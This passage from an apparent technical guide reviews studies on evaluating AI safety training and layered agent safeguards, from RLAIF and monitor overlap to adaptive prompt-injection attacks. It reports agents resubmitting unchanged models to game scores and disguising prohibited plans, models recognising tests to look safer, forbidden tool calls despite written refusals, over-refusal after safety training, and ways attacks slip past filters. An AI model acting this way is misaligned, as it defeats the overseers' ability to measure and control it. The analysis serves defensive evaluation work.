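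A separate test scored harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, using 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. Models trained on AI feedback became less harmful during training, but so did models trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the test covered so few prompts, its more than 16,000 answers provide little evidence of how the models respond to unusual requests.

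### The stronger teacher

A model trained with AI feedback may improve simply because a stronger model took part in its training. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a teacher, which writes example answers for a model to imitate, and a critic, which chooses between answers. In popular open training sets, the teacher was often GPT-3.5 and the critic was the stronger GPT-4.

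The researchers trained several open models on the same set of prompts. For RLAIF, a model first imitated the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts and then learned from the critic's choices on the other 90%. For comparison, a model imitated a teacher's answers to all the prompts. An evaluator then compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older model.

Feedback from GPT-4 raised the share of comparisons won by more than 10 percentage points for most models when GPT-3.5 was the teacher. But models that only imitated GPT-4 did as well or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

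The evaluation should have favoured RLAIF, because the same model, with the same instructions, served as critic and evaluator. A simulation suggests why RLAIF still did no better than imitating the teacher. Among 100 possible answers, the teacher's typically ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The critic could only choose among answers that the student produced, and few of these were very good. Imitation gave the student better answers directly.

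Gains from feedback also depended on the model being trained, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after learning from judgments of its own answers and 47.6% after learning from judgments of Mistral 7B's. Mistral won 71.1% with judgments of its own answers and 68.5% with judgments of Llama's.

These experiments show that many evaluations of AI feedback lack a comparison with a model trained directly on the stronger model's outputs. If the shop uses a strong model to judge its refund agent, it should also train a copy of the agent on refund decisions that the strong model makes itself. Only an improvement over that copy is evidence that the feedback helps. The experiments measured how well models follow instructions, and the models are now old, so the results don't show that AI feedback is useless for safety.

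Sharma and colleagues also point out that one terrible answer barely changes a win rate, although it can greatly reduce an average score. An agent that wins 70% of comparisons might lose the rest by writing dull replies or by taking harmful actions, such as sending $400 to a stranger. A safety evaluation therefore has to count harmful actions separately.

### A comparison of training methods on ten failures

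In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to mitigate ten kinds of misbehaviour. To rule out help from a stronger teacher, they prohibited the agents from using answers that the agents or any larger model had written. Another model read each method's code and rejected any method that broke the rules. About three-quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs as training data. Most of the methods were forms of imitation or preference training, so the study did not test RLAIF itself, but researchers could evaluate RLAIF in the same way.

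For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method had the same computing budget, about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining safety gap that the method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

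A method that raised a model's safety score from 60% to 80% would close half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which heavily penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on the third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of only 20%.

| Failure | Target model | Gap closed by the best method |
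|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Obeying injected instructions | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violations | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Seeking power | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Unsupported claims | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
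| Agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy) | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

These percentages don't show which failures are easiest to fix in general, because the target models and benchmarks differ. For most failures, the percentage is also the best of roughly 150 scores, so it is probably somewhat too high, like the result for the best of the shop's 20 instruction wordings.

The researchers therefore kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, but for some failures the hidden benchmark was a different part of one the agents had already used. The researchers also ran Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure and conversation length,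 and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Success on the hidden tests seems to depend on training against several benchmarks. When the agents worked on only one benchmark for injected instructions, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, the winning methods had almost no average effect on the other benchmarks.

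The study also compared kinds of training under the same conditions. On sycophancy, agents limited to plain imitation closed 4.5% of the gap when they chose their own data and 6.0% when they used public data. Agents that could also use self-distillation, which trains a model to match its own behaviour under better conditions, such as when no user is pressing it to agree, closed 18.7%. When any kind of training was allowed, the best method closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single search and only from benchmarks that the agents could see, so the differences need confirmation.

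### Side effects and over-refusal

To exclude methods that damaged the model's other abilities, the researchers tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

This check misses fairly large losses. Chen and colleagues say it would generally catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. With samples of equal size, an ordinary significance test would detect drops about 30% smaller, or roughly 8 to 9 points. Instruction-following declined for all ten chosen methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points, so an ordinary test would probably have flagged those five.

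Refusing legitimate requests was a more serious side effect. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B to improve on ten safety measures at once, as scored by Petri's model judge. The researchers rejected any trained model that refused harmless requests more often than the original. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best accepted model scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected models, 69 failed the refusal check. In a repeat with a 72-billion-parameter model, all twelve models that outscored the best accepted one also refused too many harmless requests.

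The judge therefore gave its highest safety scores to models that had become less useful. Without the refusal check, the researchers would have chosen one of those models. A shop that trained its refund agent only on a judge's safety ratings could expect the agent to become less useful in the same way.

In the Petri conversations, too, higher benchmark scores stopped bringing better behaviour past the middle of the ranking. On deception, the untrained model had a misconduct score of 7.5 out of 10. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced it to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

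### The comparison with human researchers

The paper also compares its agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. These participants proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. Each proposal was implemented and trained with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human participants 20%, although the paper gives 82% for the agents' best method.

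Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the experts could not see their results and try again. The agents could spend a combined 240 hours on one failure and learn from every score. The agents' figure is also the highest of many noisy scores. The result supports the claim that a cheap automated search with feedback can find better methods than experts who get one attempt, but it doesn't show that the agents had better ideas.

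*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had earlier found that an automated safety-training agent also outperformed methods that don't adapt to results. Giving each method the same number of attempts would separate the quality of its ideas from the benefit of trying again.

The agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of the benchmarks or disguised a prohibited plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

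### Recognition of tests

Training can make an agent better at recognising tests without making it safer in real use. Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves in 10% of other runs. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 8%. If training raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 2%, although the agent is just as dangerous in real use.

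In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to reason about a written specification that prohibits covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. During reinforcement learning, another model graded the outputs against the specification. When the researchers tested the trained models in situations unlike those in training, covert actions were much rarer than before, but some serious cases remained. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and further experiments indicated that this recognition reduced covert actions. Part of the measured improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

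Chen and colleagues guarded against this when they applied their approach to a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers rejected any result that made the model more likely to recognise tests. The best remaining result scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. But the 65% may be too high, because Claude Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to guide its search. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do afterwards.

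### From text to tool calls

Much safety training rewards a model for what it writes. But a refund agent can do harm through the tools it calls, so its developer needs to know whether the training affects those calls too. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a 2024 experiment in which a browser agent running on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the same model refused them in chat.

Their own study gave six models simulated tools in areas such as finance, law and medicine. The models received requests for data they were not allowed to disclose, some of which used known tricks for getting round a refusal. Each request came with neutral instructions, a warning to check authorisation and privacy first, or encouragement to use tools freely. The study produced 17,420 usable runs, including ordinary requests as controls. Fixed rules in code, rather than a model judge, identified forbidden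 tool calls. The table shows the results for the improper requests as percentages of runs.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, with warning | Refused in text but made a forbidden call, neutral | Same, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 21 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 4 | 7 |
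| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 7 | 4 |

An agent's written refusal can be a poor indicator of what it has done. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it also made a forbidden tool call. Claude did so in 7.2% of the runs where it refused in text.

But this mismatch accounts for a small part of the unsafe behaviour. With the warning, 219 runs (about 5%) combined a refusal with a forbidden call. About 35% of runs contained a forbidden call, so in roughly six out of seven of these the model didn't give a clean refusal in text. Some of the 219 may be less serious than they look, because a model might have opened a file, seen that it was private, and then declined to reveal it.

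Claude's lead calls for the same caution because, under neutral instructions, Claude used no tools in 74% of runs, which made those runs safe automatically. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. DeepSeek's score rose from 21% to 50% when the instructions encouraged tool use, mainly because it unexpectedly made fewer calls. A developer who trains an agent for safety should therefore check that it hasn't simply learned to avoid its tools.

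Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training mainly affects the choice of words. They present this as a hypothesis. Their experiment can't confirm it, because they tested finished models without varying the training and did not give the models the same requests without tools. One of their results is evidence against the hypothesis, since a written warning raised the share of runs with no forbidden call by 15 to 42 percentage points. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites the study as evidence that safety in text does not reliably carry over to tools, but adds no new data.

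Chen and colleagues' results on injected instructions suggest that some transfer is possible. The agents developed their method on benchmarks of text prompts, and it also improved the model's behaviour on a hidden benchmark in which the model used tools. However, these results cover only one type of failure in one small model.

A direct test would train two copies of the refund agent from the same starting point, repeating the training with several seeds. The judge would see only the messages to customers for one copy, and would also see every tool call for the other. The shop would then give both copies the same new requests and use code to count improper payments. If both improved equally, training on the messages alone would be enough for this task.

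Cartagena and Teixeira propose going further by using fixed rules about tool calls as the reward in training. This would remove the judge's biases but not the risk of reward hacking, so the shop would still need a measure that it keeps out of training.

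## Testing pipelines of several safeguards

Training rarely removes all of an agent's unsafe behaviour, so developers also add checks that run while the agent works. Several checks can be much safer than one or hardly safer, depending on whether they miss the same cases.

### One refund request in four layers

Suppose a customer attaches a receipt with hidden instructions to pay $400. An input filter scans the receipt first. If the filter misses the instructions, the agent may still ignore them. If the agent obeys them, an action check examines the payment it proposes. Because the payment is above $50, a staff member also has to approve it.

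| Layer | What it sees | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | the attached receipt | hidden instructions, before the agent reads them | the agent misreading an order |
| Agent | the messages, order and receipt | its own unsafe plan | an instruction it takes to be the customer's or the shop's |
| Action check | the proposed payment and the customer's messages | any payment | a false claim that looks like an ordinary one |
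| Staff approval | the payment and the case file | any refund above $50 | four refunds of $45 |

Koch and Wellbrock suggest deciding where a rule belongs by asking whether a check can observe the event, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether the check can act in time, and whether records could later prove what happened. The $50 rule meets all four conditions. A rule to treat customers fairly is not clear enough to automate, so the shop should leave it to staff.

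*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar pipeline in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An input filter scans the files and web pages the agent reads and adds a warning to anything suspicious. Fixed rules let harmless actions through, and a language model, the classifier, examines the rest. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. It doesn't see tool output either, because that can contain hidden instructions. As a result, it can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it. In the shop, a malicious receipt could not fool a check built this way, but the check also could not confirm that a genuine receipt justified the refund.

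Blocking an action can be unsafe. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle. The paper's guardrail replaces a dangerous action with a safe one. For the refund agent, a block usually only delays a payment, so the shop can manage without such a guardrail.

### How misses combine

Two checks both miss an unsafe action with probability

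P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose each check misses 10% of improper requests. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 1%, but if the second check misses 60% of what the first missed, the pair misses 6%. Of the 1,000 requests a month that would otherwise end in an improper payment, the shop would let through 10 in the first case and 60 in the second. Testing each check separately would give the same results in both cases.

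Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested for this with 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a production database. Yang checked the actions with a set of 174 fixed text patterns and with four language models acting as judges. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar test of people. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It compared the testers' decisions with its classifier's. The table shows misses as percentages.

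| First check | Second check | First misses | Second misses | Both miss, if unrelated | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | Claude Opus | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Fixed rules | Claude Opus | 13.4 | 10.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's classifier | Human testers | 11.0 | 86.4 | 9.5 | 10.4 |

The two Claude judges each missed 59 actions, and 29 of these were the same, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed. The fixed rules missed only 7 (12%) of the 59 actions that Opus missed, which is close to their overall miss rate.

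Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(share missed by all) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Two checks that each miss 10% and together miss 6% are worth ln 0.06 / ln 0.1, or 1.22 layers. When an action sent to a human for review counted as missed, any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and all four together were worth only 1.65. The fixed rules and one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

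These results do not show that fixed rules are a good safeguard in general. Yang found no significant association between the rules' misses and any judge's, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish independence. The rules' developers had also used some of the test actions to tune or extend them. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 actions from cloud computing, which they were not written for. Nobody in the tests was trying to evade the checks, but an attacker who knew the patterns could easily write an action that matched none of them.

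The human testers added almost nothing to Anthropic's classifier. They caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 937. Of the 116 that the classifier missed, the testers caught 6, so adding their approval would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Their catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and people may pay less attention in a test environment than with their own files. Still, the shop should not assume that staff who approve hundreds of refunds a day will catch what the automatic checks miss. It could test the staff by occasionally inserting an improper refund that cannot be paid out.

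Filters for chat models also catch many of the same attacks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested filters that check a model's answer before the user sees it. One reduced successful attacks by 67.0% and another by 70.8%. If the two worked independently, the share of attacks still succeeding would be 0.330 × 0.292, a reduction of 90.4%, but the measured reduction was 83.7%. The prediction is approximate because these figures are averages over five kinds of attack. Adding two more filters raised the reduction only to 87.6%.

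Researchers can measure this overlap only if every check examines the same cases. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards? (2026)* points out that testers often attack each safeguard separately and then compare which kinds of harmful request succeeded, even though in a real pipeline one prompt has to get past every safeguard. The paper therefore takes the prompts found by attacking each safeguard and runs them through all the others. The shop likewise has to measure how often the second check misses what the first one missed, because it can't work this out from separate tests.

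Estimating how often a second check misses the unsafe actions that the first check missed takes a lot of data. If the first check misses 10% of unsafe actions, a test with 560 unsafe actions leaves only about 56 for estimating this conditional miss rate. If that rate is 50%, the standard error is almost 7 percentage points.

### How false blocks accumulate

A legitimate request has to pass every check, so each added layer can increase the number of wrongful blocks. If three layers each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests and their mistakes are unrelated, the pipeline blocks 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, of them. For the shop's 99,000 legitimate requests a month, that is about 5,800 wrongful blocks. At five minutes each, they would take up about 485 hours of staff time a month.

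The total is lower when the layers' mistakes overlap, and it would still be 2% if all three layers made their mistakes on the same requests. Luo and Han found a large overlap in the loss of usefulness. The two answer filters reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 4.1% and 6.8% on their own, but by only 7.4% together. A check that resembles the others therefore tends to add little safety and reduce usefulness only slightly, while one that works differently may have a larger effect on both.

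A false block is much more likely in a long task than in a short one. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of actions and a block ends the task, the check will stop 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of tasks with 20 actions.

The harm from a false block also depends on what happens next. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, so a session of 100 actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block. But the system tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops and asks the user. Anthropic says most false blocks therefore lead to only one retry. PromptGuard2's blocks on AgentDyn did more harm because they removed information the agent needed.

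Retries also give an unsafe action more chances to get through. If a check misses 10% of unsafe attempts and the agent makes three independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A test that stops at the first block would not measure this added risk, so the shop should let each test run continue until the agent finishes or gives up.

### Ablation

An ablation study removes a system's components one at a time to find out what each contributes. For a pipeline, researchers can add or remove a layer, change the order of the layers, or test the agent without a check that was present during training.

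How much a layer adds to a pipeline often differs from what testing it alone would suggest. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the actions that the group let through but a new layer caught. With a request for human review counted as a miss, the fixed rules caught 86 such actions across the four groups and a fourth judge caught 22, even though the rules and the fourth judge had about the same miss rate when tested alone.

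Improving one layer can also fail to improve the pipeline. Adding a set of rules for cloud computing reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pipeline caught nothing new because the judges were already catching those actions. A list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of unsafe actions when used alone, yet it added 9 to the number the pipeline caught.

Removing a layer from a pipeline shows whether that layer is needed. In an independent evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to its tools, and 5.83% succeeded with an automatic reviewer. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's classifier and input filter, but only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models without those safeguards. Because so few attacks succeeded without the safeguards, the zero is almost no evidence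 that they work.

Removing one layer at a time can mislead when two layers do the same job. If the shop has two nearly identical filters, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem useless. Removing both would show that the shop needs one of them.

The order of safeguards matters if one changes what the next receives. Luo and Han combined two defences that rewrite the user's prompt. In one order, the defences reduced successful attacks by 21.9% and answer quality by 9.7%. In the other, the reductions were 30.5% and 13.9%. If every check only approves or rejects the same material, and any rejection blocks it, the order affects only cost and delay.

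With such checks, the shop doesn't need a separate test for each possible combination. It can record every check's decision on every request, even after one has rejected it, and work out the result of any combination afterwards. This doesn't work for a filter that deletes text or a check that explains its decision to the agent, because these change what the agent does next. The shop would have to test combinations that include them separately.

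The tests also have to use the same models throughout. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, but the service used an older version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had handled each call. A researcher who had not saved that field could have mistaken a change of model for a difference between test sets.

An agent trained with a check running may come to rely on it, as the spacecraft-docking agents described earlier did. Hamilton and colleagues concluded in 2022 that training this way always carries this risk. They tested each agent with the check on and off, and the shop could do the same with a refund agent trained with its action check running. It would turn the check off in a simulator and count the improper payments the agent attempts. If there are many, the agent will be dangerous whenever the check fails.

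### RAIL Guard

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared several guardrails for tool-using agents. They work for Responsible AI Labs, which develops RAIL Guard, and one person built the pipeline, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

The experiment used 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration. Three annotators agreed on which were safe. Four models went through every scenario under each of four conditions, for 6,400 runs in total. The first condition had no guardrail. In the second, RAIL Guard evaluated the agent's text and could block its tool call on that basis. In the third, it evaluated the tool call itself before the call ran. The fourth also let the agent revise its plan after a block. The table shows the results as percentages.

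| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average unsafe rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 70.2 |
| Text check | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 71.0 |
| Action check | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 70.8 |
| Action check with revision | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 71.3 |

The full system reduced the unsafe rate by a third, with a p-value of 0.007. The action check alone had a p-value of 0.027, and the text check 0.060. With a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, the significance threshold falls to 0.017, and only the full system's result meets it. The differences between the guardrails could easily be due to chance. The experiment is evidence that the full system helps, but not that checking actions is better than checking text.

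It also does not show how the two checks would perform together, because no condition combined them. Even the full system cut the unsafe rate by only a third, so an agent that needs a low rate would also need other safeguards.

The best guardrail may depend on the model. Claude was safest with the text check, perhaps because it rarely made a tool call after refusing in writing. But this result rests on few failures. All the model rates are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests they come from 250 scenarios per model instead of 400, and the p-values also fit 1,000 runs per condition better than 1,600. If so, Claude acted unsafely 6 times with the text check and 17 times with the action check. GPT-5.3 remained much less safe than the other models under every condition.

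For payments, the unsafe rate rose from 4.5% to 6.5% with the text check. With 200 runs, that would be a difference of only four failures, which would be weak evidence that the check makes a refund agent less safe.

The guardrails seem to have interfered little with legitimate work. Task completion stayed near 70% throughout, and the guardrails wrongly blocked about 2% of legitimate actions. However, a figure caption in the same paper gives task completion as 34–38%, so its level is uncertain, though it was stable in both versions. Letting agents revise their plans also seemed safe, since none of 31 revisions led to a different unsafe call. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

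### Cheap checks that call expensive ones

Running a large model on every action is slow and expensive, so many systems use a cascade, in which a cheap check examines every action and passes only suspicious ones to a better check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026)* traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, whose first stage quickly rejected most of an image using little computation.

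If the second check can overrule the first, a cascade blocks an action only when both checks flag it. Suppose each check misses 10% of unsafe actions and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones, and their mistakes are independent. When either check can block an action, the pair misses 1% of unsafe actions and wrongly blocks about 4% of legitimate ones. In a cascade, the pair misses 19% and wrongly blocks 0.04%. The first check therefore has to be very sensitive, because the second check never examines the actions it lets through.

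Claude Code's classifier has a fast first stage that gives a yes-or-no answer and a slower second stage that reasons about anything the first one flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overstepping missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
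| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the final miss rate of 17% is about 9% to 30%.

At the same rates, the shop would let through 66 improper payments a month using the first stage alone and 170 using both. The second stage would prevent about 8,000 false blocks, saving 668 hours of staff time. If each improper payment costs $40, the extra 104 cost $4,160, and the second stage is clearly worthwhile. If each costs $400, the extra payments cost $41,600, or about $62 for each hour saved, and the shop might prefer to use the first stage alone.

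The savings in computing cost are easy to estimate. If the cheap check costs c₁ per case, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share e goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports compute figures for systems that guard Anthropic's chat models against requests for help with weapons. In one cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. On average, the cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The final system replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the chat model produces anyway as it writes. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's.

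| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

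The paper's headline claim of a fortyfold reduction in compute compares the last system with the second, which used the most. Some of the reduction came from newer models and better software. For example, updating the larger classifier alone cut its compute by a factor of three.

The refusal rates also need checking. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for Anthropic's 2025 system, which also increased compute by 23%. But their rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of the other new systems refused less than the final one. The probe's main advantage is therefore that it uses less compute.

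It is also less certain that the final system is the hardest to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of such weaknesses is about one in 42,000, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest design. The attempts were not independent either, since testers learn from their failures.

The probe seemed to make different mistakes from the separate classifiers. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, averaging its score with a classifier's worked better than averaging two classifiers' scores, which fits Yang's finding that different kinds of checks overlap less. But a probe, like the importance sampling described earlier, works only if the shop can access the model's internals.

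A pipeline's delay depends on how many checks run and whether they run one after another. Luo and Han measured the average delay that three combinations of filters added to a chat model's answers.

| Combination | Fewer successful attacks | Loss of answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small input filters | 86.7% | 9.6% | none |
| Two input and two answer filters | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
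| Two input filters, a rewritten prompt and three answer filters | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 seconds |

Two measures of usefulness ranked these combinations differently. The pair of small filters reduced answer quality the most. But when the researchers tested all three combinations on newer models with 250 harmless prompts that look risky, that pair refused only 1.2% of the prompts, while the others refused 7.2 to 8.0%. The refusal rate would matter more to a shop whose customers often ask innocent questions about fraud or stolen cards.

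A two-second delay is tolerable once, but an agent may incur it at every step. Running the largest combination at each of 20 steps would add about 43 seconds to the task. The shop can reduce this by skipping the checks for actions that only look something up, as Claude Code does, while still running all of them before a payment.

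## Testing against attackers who adapt

Many of the attack success rates so far come from attacks that researchers wrote in advance and used unchanged against every defence. Real attackers can notice that an attempt failed and try something else. An adaptive attack is adjusted to the particular defence, and often has a much higher success rate than a fixed one.

### Why fixed attacks give a lower bound

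A fixed test measures how often the attacks on a list succeed. An attacker can use any attack on the list or invent a new one, so their best attack succeeds at least as often as the best one on the list. Apart from sampling error, the test therefore gives only a lower bound on the agent's vulnerability.

The result is even weaker evidence if the developer tuned the defence on the same list. Suppose the shop adjusts its input filter until it catches all 200 malicious receipts in a public collection. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the filter was tuned on those receipts and because a fraudster has no reason to choose his from the collection. The filter may only have learned to recognise features that the 200 receipts happen to share.

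*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, measures how much adaptation helps attackers. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted earlier attacks well. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on held-out office tasks, where the strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting.

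Ma and colleagues automated this kind of test in AutoDojo. A language model revises an attack over six rounds, given only the success rates of earlier versions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against four defences on GPT-4o-mini, for AutoDojo and for AgentDojo's standard fixed attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDyn, fixed | AgentDyn, adaptive |
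|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 | 6.6 | 14.8 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| ProtectAI | 7.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 19.1 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 | 21.4 | 36.6 |

On AgentDojo, PIGuard was the best of the four against the fixed attack but only third against the adaptive one, so the fixed test gave the wrong ranking as well as the wrong rates. PIGuard's 28.0% is about 109 of 389 cases, far too many to be due to chance. DRIFT's increase is less certain because it is only about 15 cases.

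As with the Claude models in the evaluation Anthropic commissioned, a low attack success rate may be due to the model rather than the defence. The fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

Adaptive tests also give only a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases, while the fixed attack succeeded in about 59% (calculated from the paper's results for each type of task). Ma and colleagues explain that AutoDojo's final attack must differ from all the attacks it started with, even if one of those worked better. A tester should therefore run both fixed and adaptive attacks and report the higher success rate for each defence.

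The most resistant defences restrict what the agent can do or where its data can go. Ma and colleagues argue that two of these, CaMeL and ROPE, can withstand any rewording of an attack as long as their policies are correct. But AutoDojo does not search for mistakes in the policies, so it can't show that there are none. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, which makes an independent test more desirable.

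Adaptive attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more open. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside material. The second figure comes from only four user tasks, but the shop still has reason to think that an agent told to "deal with this customer's file" is easier to divert than one told to refund $30 on a named order.

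### What a fair comparison fixes

Testers who spend a week attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another will learn little about which is better. They should set the attacker's knowledge, access, number of attempts and budget in advance, and put equal effort into attacking each defence.

| Condition | In AutoDojo | A possible choice for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the general types of defence, but not which one is in use | how the filter and action check work |
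| Access | part of a document the agent reads, and a count of successes | messages and attached files, and whether a refund arrives |
| Attempts | six rounds for each attack goal | five claims before the shop suspends the account |
| Budget | the use of one commercial language model | $500 and a week of work |

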